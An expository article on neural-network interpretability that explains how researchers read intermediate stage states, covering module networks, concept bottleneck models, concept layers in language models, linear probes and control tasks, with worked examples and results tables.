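# Reading a neural network's computation from the states between its stages

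## What a stage state is, and what reading one means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes on examples. Many networks compute in stages. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each stage turns the list it receives into a new one, and a readout converts the last list into an answer. A stage state is the list that one stage passes to the next. Anyone who runs the network can record these states in full, so they are a natural place to look for an explanation of how the network got from the input to the answer.

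Recording the states is easier than interpreting them. A language model's state at a single word can consist of several thousand unlabelled numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpretability research tries to describe the computations of AI systems in terms people can understand. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks and sorted them partly by whether they make a network easier to study during training or interpret it afterwards, a division that remains in the field.

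### Networks as chains of stages

Write h_0 for the input once it is in numerical form, and h_k for the state after stage k. In the simplest case each state depends only on the one before it:

h_k = f_k(h_{k-1})

Here f_k is the computation that stage k performs. The formula covers at least four kinds of stage.

A module is a part of a network with its own parameters and, by design or by training, its own job. In a neural module network, a program assembles a new network for each question from small learned modules with names such as find and count. Each module's output is a stage state.

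Deep networks are built from layers, each with its own parameters but no assigned function. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the state consists of one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as adding two things to this state: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The state after layer 10 is therefore the sum of the input and everything that ten layers have added. An analyst who records it sees the total without the separate contributions.

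A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and each iteration is a stage. The functions f_1, f_2 and so on are therefore all the same function. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) write the step as h_t = f(h_{t-1} + e_t), where e_t is a learned vector that marks the iteration number. Their model with a four-layer block and eight iterations performs as many layer evaluations as an ordinary 32-layer transformer, but has 3.22 million parameters where the ordinary one has 25.72 million.

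A latent thought is a hidden vector that a language model feeds back to itself in place of a written reasoning step. Language models usually reason by writing intermediate steps as text, so at every step the model reduces its hidden vector to a single token and continues from there. Coconut, which *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes as an early example of latent reasoning, skips this reduction and feeds the hidden state straight back as the next input. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) express written reasoning as Decode(Transform(x_t, S_t)), where x_t is the current vector and S_t is what the model has stored from earlier steps. Latent reasoning drops the Decode, leaving z_{t+1} = Transform(z_t, S_t). They estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960, about 2,700 times as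 much, though a trained model may not use all of that capacity. Latent reasoning also leaves no written steps to read.

If the simple chain formula holds strictly, everything the network does after stage k depends on the input only through h_k. Two inputs that produce the same h_k must therefore produce the same answer, and an analyst who understands h_k completely doesn't need to examine the input or the earlier states to explain what the later stages do.

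Real networks often break this condition, and a more honest formula is

h_k = f_k(h_{k-1}, h_0, S_k)

where S_k again stands for stored earlier states. In a standard transformer, as Zhu and colleagues describe, the store is the key-value cache, a pair of matrices that grows with the length of the text. Some looped models receive the original input again on every pass; Sesodia and colleagues left this out of theirs on purpose, to isolate the effect of the loop. In module networks a later module may receive the features of the image alongside the output of the module before it. Even a plain stack of layers has a trap of this sort, because its state is a vector for every token and researchers often examine only one of them, typically the one just before the answer. A fact that is missing from that vector may sit at another token, from which a later layer can fetch it.

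### Contained, readable, used

People who say a network "represents" something at a certain stage may mean that the state contains the information, that people can read it there, or that later stages use it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

In the statistical sense, a state contains information about dogs if knowing the state improves one's guess about them. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that this demands little, since on the broadest conception any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of it. In a strict chain, whatever h_k contains about a photograph was already in the pixels. Each stage can at best preserve that information, but it can change the format. For example, the signal that leaves the retina already carries the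 identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder can pick out that identity only after much further processing.

How readable a state is depends on the reader and the reader's tools. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. They mostly consider whether a format suits the later parts of the same system, which can differ from what suits a person. A later layer may easily use a pattern that no researcher has managed to interpret, and researchers can train a decoder powerful enough to extract facts that the network itself cannot. The usual compromise is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from the state. Researchers commonly restrict it to a weighted sum of the state's numbers, as a rough stand-in for what the next layer could do. For language models, they can also use vocabulary projection, which passes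 a hidden state through the model's own output layer to obtain words.

A later stage uses the information about dogs if changing that information, and nothing else, would change what the later stage does. Correlations cannot establish this. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls may be easy to decode from the rat's neural activity and still make no difference to where the rat goes. Researchers can also know that activity is used without knowing exactly what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and governs the frog's strike at prey, but they still debate what exactly the activity there stands for. To establish use in a network, researchers intervene, for instance by activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another and measures the effect on the output.

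Some philosophers include two of the three claims in their definition of a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, which require, among other things, that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use this information to perform a given task. On this view, the same state could represent colour for one question and not for another. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying the definition to a task makes it less general and so reduces its explanatory power. But the task-specific definition has a practical advantage for work on stage states, because every experiment on use measures an effect on a particular output.

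### Why hidden vectors are hard to read

A unit is a single number in a state or inside a stage. Trained networks mostly use distributed coding, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units and no single unit is enough to identify it. Many units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit might be active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Both properties make these networks harder to read than one that kept a separate number for each concept, such as one for "dog" and one for "black".

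The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is that the world has more features worth tracking than a state has numbers. Because most features are absent at any given moment, a network can assign each one a direction in the space of possible states and let the directions overlap. In an invented example with two units and three concepts, dog is (1, 0), cat is (−0.5, 0.87) and car is (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present, it can be identified by taking the dot product of the state with each direction, which gives 1 for that concept and about −0.5 for the other two. But the first unit responds to all three concepts, so a person who watched it alone would learn little. If all three concepts appear together, their vectors add up to (0, 0), which is also the state for an empty scene, so the scheme works well only when concepts rarely appear together. Räuker and colleagues treated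 the origin of polysemantic units as an open question in 2022, and this explanation still has critics. Whatever the origin, someone who labels a unit "dog" after seeing it respond to a few pictures of dogs has probably identified only part of what it responds to.

Recent work is more encouraging about units inside a stage. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject. They looked for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. About 200 individual neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's behaviour on this task, which is as compact as circuits made from features learned with a separate model. The sentences came from four simple templates, so this is a favourable case, and a small circuit can still be hard to read.

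Where they looked also mattered a great deal. They used the neurons inside the feed-forward network, before that network compresses its result and adds it to the running sum. When they used the compressed outputs instead, the circuits were about a hundred times larger. They hypothesize that inside the feed-forward network a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which encourages features to line up with single numbers, and that nothing comparable happens to the output. If so, a transformer's stage state is harder to read number by number than the inside of the stage that produced it.

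### A worked example

A module network shows what a readable state looks like when the design goes well. The program below comes from Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*; the picture and all the numbers are invented. The question is "Are all the dogs black?", and the program for it is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

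An object detector has drawn four boxes, around two black dogs, a brown dog and a white cat. The find module gives each box a probability that it contains a dog. The filter module takes those four probabilities and should keep only the boxes with black dogs. The count module adds up the probabilities it receives, and the equal module rounds two such sums to whole numbers and compares them.

| Box | find[dogs] | filter[black] | Faulty find[dogs] | filter[black] after faulty find |
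|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Black dog | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Brown dog | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| White cat | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 2.80 | 1.89 | 2.85 | 1.89 |

When find works, the sums round to 3 and 2, which are not equal, so the answer is no, which is correct. All three claims hold for the state after find. It contains information about the dogs, a person can read it box by box, and count uses it, because count receives no other input.

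Suppose that find misses the brown dog and picks the cat, while filter still keeps the two black dogs. The sums are 2.85 and 1.89, which again round to 3 and 2, so the answer is again no. A test that scores only answers would pass this network, but someone who looks at the four numbers after find would see the fault at once. The same fault can make the answer wrong. If the cat is not in the picture, the faulty find gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, which sum to 1.95, and the filter output sums to 1.87. Both round to 2, so the network answers that all the dogs are black even though one is brown.

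Subramanian and colleagues show a similar real case. Their basic network correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, although its find module had missed one of the dogs, because find was doing part of the work meant for the filter module.

The example is clear partly because count only adds probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a more flexible count module that receives the boxes' visual features along with their probabilities. Such a module can learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself, and then the answer no longer depends only on the four numbers. The researchers also mention a problem with plain addition: if twenty boxes each get a probability of 5 per cent, count returns 1, although a person would read each probability as "nothing here".

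### Faithfulness

A person who reads the program and the states concludes that the network found the dogs, kept the black ones and compared the counts. This account of the computation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the account is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because sensible-looking highlights would appear with correct answers. But the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its answers.

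Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval is not evidence of faithfulness. They also hold that a claim of "inherent interpretability" needs the same testing as any other, which applies to a module labeled "find". They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an account that people can follow simplifies the computation. Some input will therefore always expose a mismatch, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

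How to measure the degree depends on the kind of account. For circuits, Arora and colleagues use a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". For m(circuit), they replace every component outside the circuit with its average activation, and for m(nothing) they do the same to all the components under study. A circuit that restores three quarters of the difference scores 0.75, and one that restores all of it scores 1. For module networks, Subramanian and colleagues define module-wise faithfulness, which measures whether each module has learned its intended operation by comparing its outputs with boxes that human annotators drew. Human labels are legitimate here, despite Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against them, because the claim under test is that the find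 module locates what a person would call a dog. The two measures test different things. A circuit can score 1 even if no one can name any of its parts, and a find module can match the annotators perfectly even when a flexible count module doesn't use its output.

Researchers differ on how best to get a faithful account. Some favor designing the states to be readable, as with find and filter. Others favor taking a trained network as it is and decoding its states with probes and vocabulary projections. A third group favors circuit analysis, which traces effects to the components that cause them. They disagree on five questions. Does each module do the job its name describes? Does a state carry more information than its label covers? Do later stages use what a probe can decode? If nobody can decode a step, does that mean it didn't happen? Can researchers find or train readable modules in networks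 that did not start out with any?

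## The case for designing stages whose states people can read

Supporters of readable design think people should decide what a stage's state means before training begins. They give each stage one job and an output format with a fixed meaning, such as "the probability that this box contains a dog". If training goes as planned, the recorded states already form an explanation. Someone investigating a wrong answer can check the states in order, find the first faulty one, replace it by hand and rerun the remaining stages.

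Part of the case for readable states is an objection to the usual tools for explaining models, including probes and written chains of reasoning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's training never made these explanations a valid way to read its computation. They have a stake in the argument because they work at Guide Labs, which builds language models whose training is meant to make their explanations valid.

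*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. She might want to know whether the network treated the joint space as too narrow, or how the grade would change if she pointed out a bone spur. An ordinary network goes straight from pixels to a grade, so she cannot find out either.

In some systems, people can follow what the modules exchange even though each module is a black box. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) calls this "modular transparency". Its example is an image classifier that examines one small patch of a picture at a time. A user can review the sequence of locations it examined, even though the networks that chose them are opaque.

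### Assembling a network from a question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced module networks for answering questions about images. The researchers noticed that such questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" overlaps with both "What color is the dog?" and "Where is the cat?", so a small network that locates dogs could be used for every question about dogs. Their system works in three steps.

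First, a parser turns the question into a short symbolic expression. Andreas and colleagues used an off-the-shelf grammar parser and a few rules that keep the words closest to the question word, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck).

Next, fixed rules turn the expression into a program. The innermost words become modules that look at the image, the words around them become modules that change or merge what those found, and the outermost word becomes a module that answers. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the program is

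measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))

Finally, an executor connects the modules in that order and runs them on the image.

| Module | Receives | Passes on | Intended job |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend[circle] | Image | Attention map | Mark the circles |
| re-attend[above] | Attention map | Attention map | Move the marked area upwards |
| combine[and] | Two attention maps | Attention map | Keep what both maps mark |
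| measure[is] | Attention map | Answer | Decide whether anything is marked |
| classify[color] | Image and attention map | Answer | Name the colour of the marked area |

Later papers renamed some of these. In *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022), for instance, "What colour is the vase?" becomes describe[colour](find[vase]).

An attention map is a grid with one number for each region of the image, and the number should be high where the module detects its target. It plays the same role as the list of box probabilities in the dog example above. Anyone can lay the grid over the picture and see what a module marked. The numbers don't have to add up to 1. This matters for counting because, if they did, one dog and three dogs would give the same total.

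Training uses only images, questions and correct answers, with no instruction about what each module should do. Andreas and colleagues call the modules' labels "a notational convenience". Modules are pushed to specialize because they are reused. The same attend[dog] module runs in every question about dogs, so if it marked couches, many answers would be wrong. In the examples Andreas and colleagues inspected, the colour detectors and the shifts behaved as intended, but we would need a proper measurement to know whether modules in general do what their names describe.

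Reusing modules also improved accuracy. On 244 yes-or-no questions about synthetic images of coloured shapes, the module network answered 90.6 per cent correctly. A non-modular network got 65.3 per cent, barely better than the 63.0 per cent from always giving the more common answer. Andreas and colleagues then trained the module network without the longest questions, which need six modules. It still answered 89.7 per cent of them correctly, which suggests that modules keep working in combinations that were absent from training.

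Photographs were harder for the modules, which on their own answered 42.7 per cent of a large set of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 54.8 per cent when Andreas and colleagues added a second network that predicts an answer from the question alone, and averaged its prediction with the modules' answer. This second network can predict that a bear is brown without using the picture. Because part of the final answer now bypasses the modules, the attention maps no longer fully explain it.

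The parser was another weak point. It reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely). *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) tried the same parser on CLEVR, a dataset of longer questions about computer-generated scenes. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of the program fragments it produced mentioned the cylinder. A person can read such a program, but the computation it describes doesn't address the question.

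### Learning the program as well

*Learning to Reason* (2017) replaced the parser with a trained network that predicts the program from the question. This made the system harder to train, because networks normally learn through many small adjustments, but the choice between modules is all or nothing. The system did well only when it could also learn from example programs, known as expert layouts. Without them, its accuracy on CLEVR fell from 83.7 to 69.0 per cent.

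Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, made the choice gradual. At each step, a controller gives every module a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks out the relevant words of the question. All the modules then run, and the network averages their results:

A^(t+1) = Σ_m w_m^(t) · A_m^(t)

Here A^(t+1) is the memory passed to the next step, A_m^(t) is the memory as module m alone would leave it, and w_m^(t) is that module's weight. If Find has a weight of 0.98, the next memory is almost what Find alone would produce. A small change in the weights makes a small change in the answer, so ordinary training can tune the controller.

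The memory is a stack of attention maps, in which the last map in is the first out. For the question "How many objects are right of the blue object?", the Find module puts a map of the blue object on the stack. Transform removes that map and adds one that marks the area to the object's right. Answer removes the second map and produces the count. Comparison questions need the stack more, because it has to hold two maps until the Compare module removes both. Hu and colleagues chose a stack over a more general memory so that modules would behave like functions in a computer program, which exchange only arguments and results.

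Some modules can only perform the operation they are named for. The And module takes the smaller of two numbers at each location and the Or module takes the larger, so neither has trained parameters. The Answer module is less constrained because, like the flexible count module described earlier, it also receives visual features.

The trained controller put more than 98 per cent of the weight on a single module at a typical step, and more than 99.99 per cent if trained with expert layouts. When Hu and colleagues forced it to use only the highest-weighted module at each step, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. A display that shows one module per step therefore leaves out little of the controller's choice. Expert layouts also mattered less than before. The network reached 96.5 per cent accuracy on CLEVR with them and 93.0 per cent without them.

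### What people could tell from the steps

Earlier papers had described module networks as interpretable but had not tested this with people. Hu and colleagues ran two tests with human evaluators, comparing their network with MAC, a leading model that also works in steps and attends to particular words and image regions at each step, but has no named modules.

In the first test, evaluators saw the words and regions that a model attended to at every step, and its final answer. They rated how clearly they understood what the model was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second test, the researchers hid the final answer and asked the evaluators whether the model had got the question right. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

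| Model | Average clarity (1 to 4) | Correct guesses about success or failure (95% interval) | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Module network, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The module network's clarity ratings were almost a full point higher than MAC's on a four-point scale. Some of this gap may come from length, because MAC always ran for 12 steps and the module network used fewer on average.

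The prediction test is much less decisive. Hu and colleagues conclude that their network helps people predict when it will fail. Evaluators beat chance for the version without expert layouts, but the interval for that version is 55.8 to 69.2 per cent, and MAC's is 49.6 to 63.4. Intervals this wide correspond to only about 200 judgements per model, too few to establish a six-point difference.

The version with the clearest steps had the lowest prediction score, which was consistent with guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that a network trained on expert layouts learns to produce an intuitive-looking program that may not reflect how it solves the problem. If they are right, the steps became clearer but less faithful, and evaluators had no way to notice.

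MAC was also more accurate. It got 1.1 per cent of the questions wrong, while the module network got 3.5 per cent wrong with expert layouts and 7.0 per cent without them. Hu and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Their study gives good evidence that people find named steps easier to follow, but only weak evidence that following them helps people catch mistakes.

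### Locating a fault on a production line

Fault-finding is easier to picture when a network's stages correspond to physical stages. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) presents such a network for semiconductor manufacturing. A wafer goes through many processing stages, and sensors record temperature, pressure and other conditions at each. Properties such as resistance and flatness are expensive to measure directly, so the network predicts from the sensor readings whether these properties will pass inspection.

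The network has a module for each type of production stage. All the modules share a set of small networks, called prototypes, which Zhang and colleagues intend as stand-ins for basic operations such as heating. At stage t, the module takes the sensor readings X_t and the previous state h_{t-1}, assigns a weight to each prototype, and combines the prototypes' outputs into a new state h_t. A classifier then uses h_t to predict whether the wafer will pass or fail on each property. An engineer can read these predictions stage by stage and see when a wafer starts to look defective.

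The design improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they trained on some groups of products and tested on others, their network came first or joint first on 8 of 10 properties. Its average AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when they removed both the prototypes and the stage modules.

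Zhang and colleagues checked their interpretation of the stages only indirectly. If the modules reflect real manufacturing functions, related products should have similar prototype weights. They compared the similarity of the weights with the similarity of the products and found correlations of 0.71 between product groups and 0.75 within them, each calculated from about ten data points. But the network computes the weights from the sensor readings, so products with similar readings would tend to get similar weights even if no prototype matched a physical operation. Zhang and colleagues propose using the network for fault diagnosis, but they don't report using it to trace a known fault to the stage that caused it.

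The architecture imposes another limit, because each stage passes only h_t, an unlabeled vector, to the next. An engineer who knew that a pass-or-fail prediction was wrong could overwrite it, but the next stage would not receive the correction because the predictions are a side output.

### Putting the readable values in the path

A concept bottleneck model avoids that problem by making the readable values the only input to the final stage. One network, g, takes the input x and predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance. Another network, f, predicts the answer y from this list alone:

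x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. The first was to rate the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays, and the concepts were ten features that radiologists grade, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 species each bird belonged to in about 12,000 photographs, and the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

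They compared three ways of training the two networks. Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts and teaches f to predict the answer from their true values, so f meets g's mistakes only when the model is in use. Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that can use the middle layer in any way that improves the answer. A very large λ amounts to sequential training. Joint training can improve accuracy because g may adjust the concept values to help f predict the answer, but the adjusted values may then carry information beyond their labels, a problem called leakage.

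| Training | X-ray error (root mean square, on the 0–3 scale) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

All three bottleneck versions did at least as well as the ordinary network on X-rays, but on birds the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The X-ray task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use the same ten features to decide the grade.

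Koh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts could be read from an ordinary network by training linear probes on its layers. The probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck did. Their error was 0.68 on X-rays, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck, and 9 per cent on birds, compared with 3 per cent. This supports the designers' view that people who know which concepts they want should train the network to predict them, though a more powerful probe might have narrowed the gap.

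Besides helping with explanation, the concepts reduced errors when backgrounds changed. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, and a network that learns it is less likely to rely on any one of them.

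### Correcting a concept by hand

To simulate an expert correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts in the X-ray task with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model had the lowest error once all ten values were correct, because its f had been trained on true values. It did slightly worse than the others when no values were corrected.

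Corrections did not always help. In one joint model, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which gave the answer far more weight than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased its error. The numbers in the middle layer no longer matched the concepts they were labelled with, so the true values were the wrong input for f. Corrections also worked less well when f was a simple weighted sum, even though the model's accuracy before correction was about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. They conclude that accurate concepts and answers do not guarantee that interventions will work.

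On the bird task, accuracy did not improve much until several groups of attributes were corrected. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic, because they assumed an expert who never makes mistakes and birds that always match the standard description of their species.

Most of the extra work is annotating the training examples with every concept. Good concepts can offset some of this work by reducing the number of examples needed. On X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. But the method still needs a list of concepts that covers the task. A direct connection from x to y can make up for gaps in the list, but then correcting a concept may not have its full effect on y, because the direct connection may carry the same information.

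### Concept layers in language models

Ten concepts can't cover everything a language model might discuss, so Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a much longer list. They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. They used the labeled text to train Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that generates text by filling in masked tokens.

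Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. In simplified form, the layer writes the final state as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder:

h = c_1 e_1 + c_2 e_2 + … + r

Here e_i is the vector for concept i, c_i is how strongly the concept is present, and r is the remainder, which holds everything the named concepts miss. The output layer scores each possible token by a dot product with h, so the score is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. If a "law" concept contributes 2.0 to the score for "court", setting that concept to zero lowers the score by exactly 2.0. This sum is exact only for the last step. It doesn't explain how the layers below computed the concept strengths, and the remainder is a side channel of the kind Koh and colleagues warned about.

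Madsen and colleagues report that the readable layer takes up only 4 per cent of the parameters, and that the performance lost by adding it stayed roughly constant as they increased training compute a thousandfold. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also found that larger models predicted the concepts better and sent more of each prediction through them. These are the developers' own results, on interpretability measures that they defined.

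Other designs fix the format of the state but leave researchers to work out its meaning after training. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a model with built-in sparse layers, where only a limited number of units can be active at once. When researchers amplified a unit they had associated with work, the model continued "Once upon a time" with noticeably more text about work. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) sets out a more systematic version of this test. It steers continuations of 30 news openings towards each of 100 concepts, such as religion and war. A language model then scores how far the text moved towards the concept and how fluent it remained. Success on this test shows that a unit can change the topic. Koh and colleagues wanted a stronger property, that correcting a concept leads to a better answer.

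In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested that stronger property on an early release of Steerling-8B. They asked the model to pick out urgent cases from descriptions of patients. It caught 47 of the 132 dangerous cases that a physician had written. For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts most closely associated with correct detection of that type of danger and set them to a chosen strength.

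The best of these settings fixed 17 of the 85 misses but lost 25 of the 47 correct detections, so the model caught fewer dangerous cases than before. This setting switched the selected concepts off, which should have made danger harder to detect if the concepts worked as their selection implied. Switching off random concepts fixed 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and Basu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this result and that of the targeted intervention.

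This is a poor result for correction by hand, but the procedure differed from the one Koh and colleagues had in mind, because no physician examined the concept values and corrected the wrong ones. The researchers chose concepts by statistical association and set 20 of them to the same value at once, which may produce states unlike any in the model's training. The outcome was similar when they used more typical values, taken from cases the model had detected correctly, which fixed 19 misses and broke 24 correct detections. The choice of task may also have mattered. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues built the library from web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, so it may lack the distinctions that triage decisions need.

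## The case for decoding states after training with probes and vocabulary projections

Steerling-8B's readable layer required a huge body of concept-labelled text, and few developers of capable networks make that much effort. Researchers who favour decoding leave the network as it is and interpret its recorded states. They either train a probe to predict a chosen property from the states, or project the states onto the vocabulary using the part of the network that already turns states into words.

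A reader, such as a probe or vocabulary projection, works on a finished model without changing its behaviour, and usually takes far less compute to build than the model did. A successful reading shows that the state contains the information in a form this reader can extract, but not that later stages use it. A failed reading shows even less, because a different reader might succeed on the same state.

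### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool for studying deep networks. They compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. A linear probe for stage k computes

softmax(A h_k + b)

Here h_k is the state, A contains a row of weights for each possible label, and b contains a constant for each label. The expression inside the brackets gives one score per label. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

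To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the network, record h_k for each, and adjust A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. They keep the network fixed and test the probe on examples it has not seen. Training a probe this simple cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, so a low score is unlikely to result from an unlucky training run.

Alain and Bengio fitted probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers, to predict which object a photograph shows. The probes' error rate was 94 per cent after the first block, 87 per cent after the fourth, 77 per cent after the eighth, 57 per cent after the twelfth and 31 per cent after the last. The error fell at almost every block, even though training puts direct pressure only on the final layer to make the classes easy to separate. Measuring probe error along a network shows where a property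 becomes easy to read.

The later probes had more inputs, which may explain part of the fall in error. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of the state (a grid of numbers for one feature) over the whole picture, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error also fell from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

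They also probed a small network for recognizing handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the network learned to represent the property, because random layers can also make a property easier to read.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised a more serious problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a state preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For example, a probe trained to label parts of speech could identify the word "dog" from its state and apply a memorized rule that "dog" is usually a noun, without using anything the network had computed about the sentence's grammar.

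Their solution was to give the probe a second task that has nothing to do with language. In this control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. If "dog" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

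They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The table shows results for naming each word's part of speech and for finding the word it depends on grammatically. The bilinear probe extends the linear probe to pairs of words. The other probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
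| Network, 1,000 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | Part of speech | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | Grammatical dependency | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | Grammatical dependency | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the linear probe was almost as accurate as the large network, which scored 97.3 per cent. But the large network also learned almost all the arbitrary tags, so that score is weak evidence about ELMo. On dependencies, the large network did slightly better at the arbitrary task than at the grammatical one. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorized 71.2 per cent of the arbitrary tags.

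Selectivity can also change which stage looks better. A linear probe read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes. The first layer's higher accuracy is therefore not clear evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

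*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. It tested a probe built from prompts, which scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had indicated the opposite. But a probe can memorize a tag for "dog" only if the state makes "dog" easy to recognize, so the control score depends partly on the state, and low selectivity is ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets low selectivity cautiously, as a sign that researchers cannot tell what the probe relied on.

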